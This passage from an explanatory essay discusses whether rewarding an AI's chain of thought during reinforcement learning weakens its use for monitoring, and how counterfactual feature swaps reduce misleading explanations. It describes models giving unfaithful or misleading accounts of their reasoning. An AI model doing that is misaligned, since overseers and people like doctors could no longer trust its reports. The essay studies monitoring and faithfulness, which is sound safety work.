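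In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, though it has disclosed that graders accidentally saw it in some training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that this exposure did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to make the reasoning meaningfully less informative. Some exposure may therefore do little harm, but neither result shows that deliberate, sustained rewards for the reasoning would be safe.

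There is still a case for supervising reasoning. Feedback on a wrong step can teach a model things that feedback on the final answer doesn't. A reader can also check a proof line by line, so its value doesn't depend on whether it describes how the model found the result. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest similarly treating models' explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which limits this approach to claims that the doctor can check herself.

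Ferreira and colleagues give the reward model information about whether a feature affected the answer. They replace the forbidden solution or the profession in the prompt and compare the new answer with the original. In both tasks, this reduced misleading explanations. But someone has to choose which feature to replace. For the lung scan, testing the streak would mean running the classifier again without it, and a physician who sees an explanation that highlights only lung tissue would have no reason to request that test.
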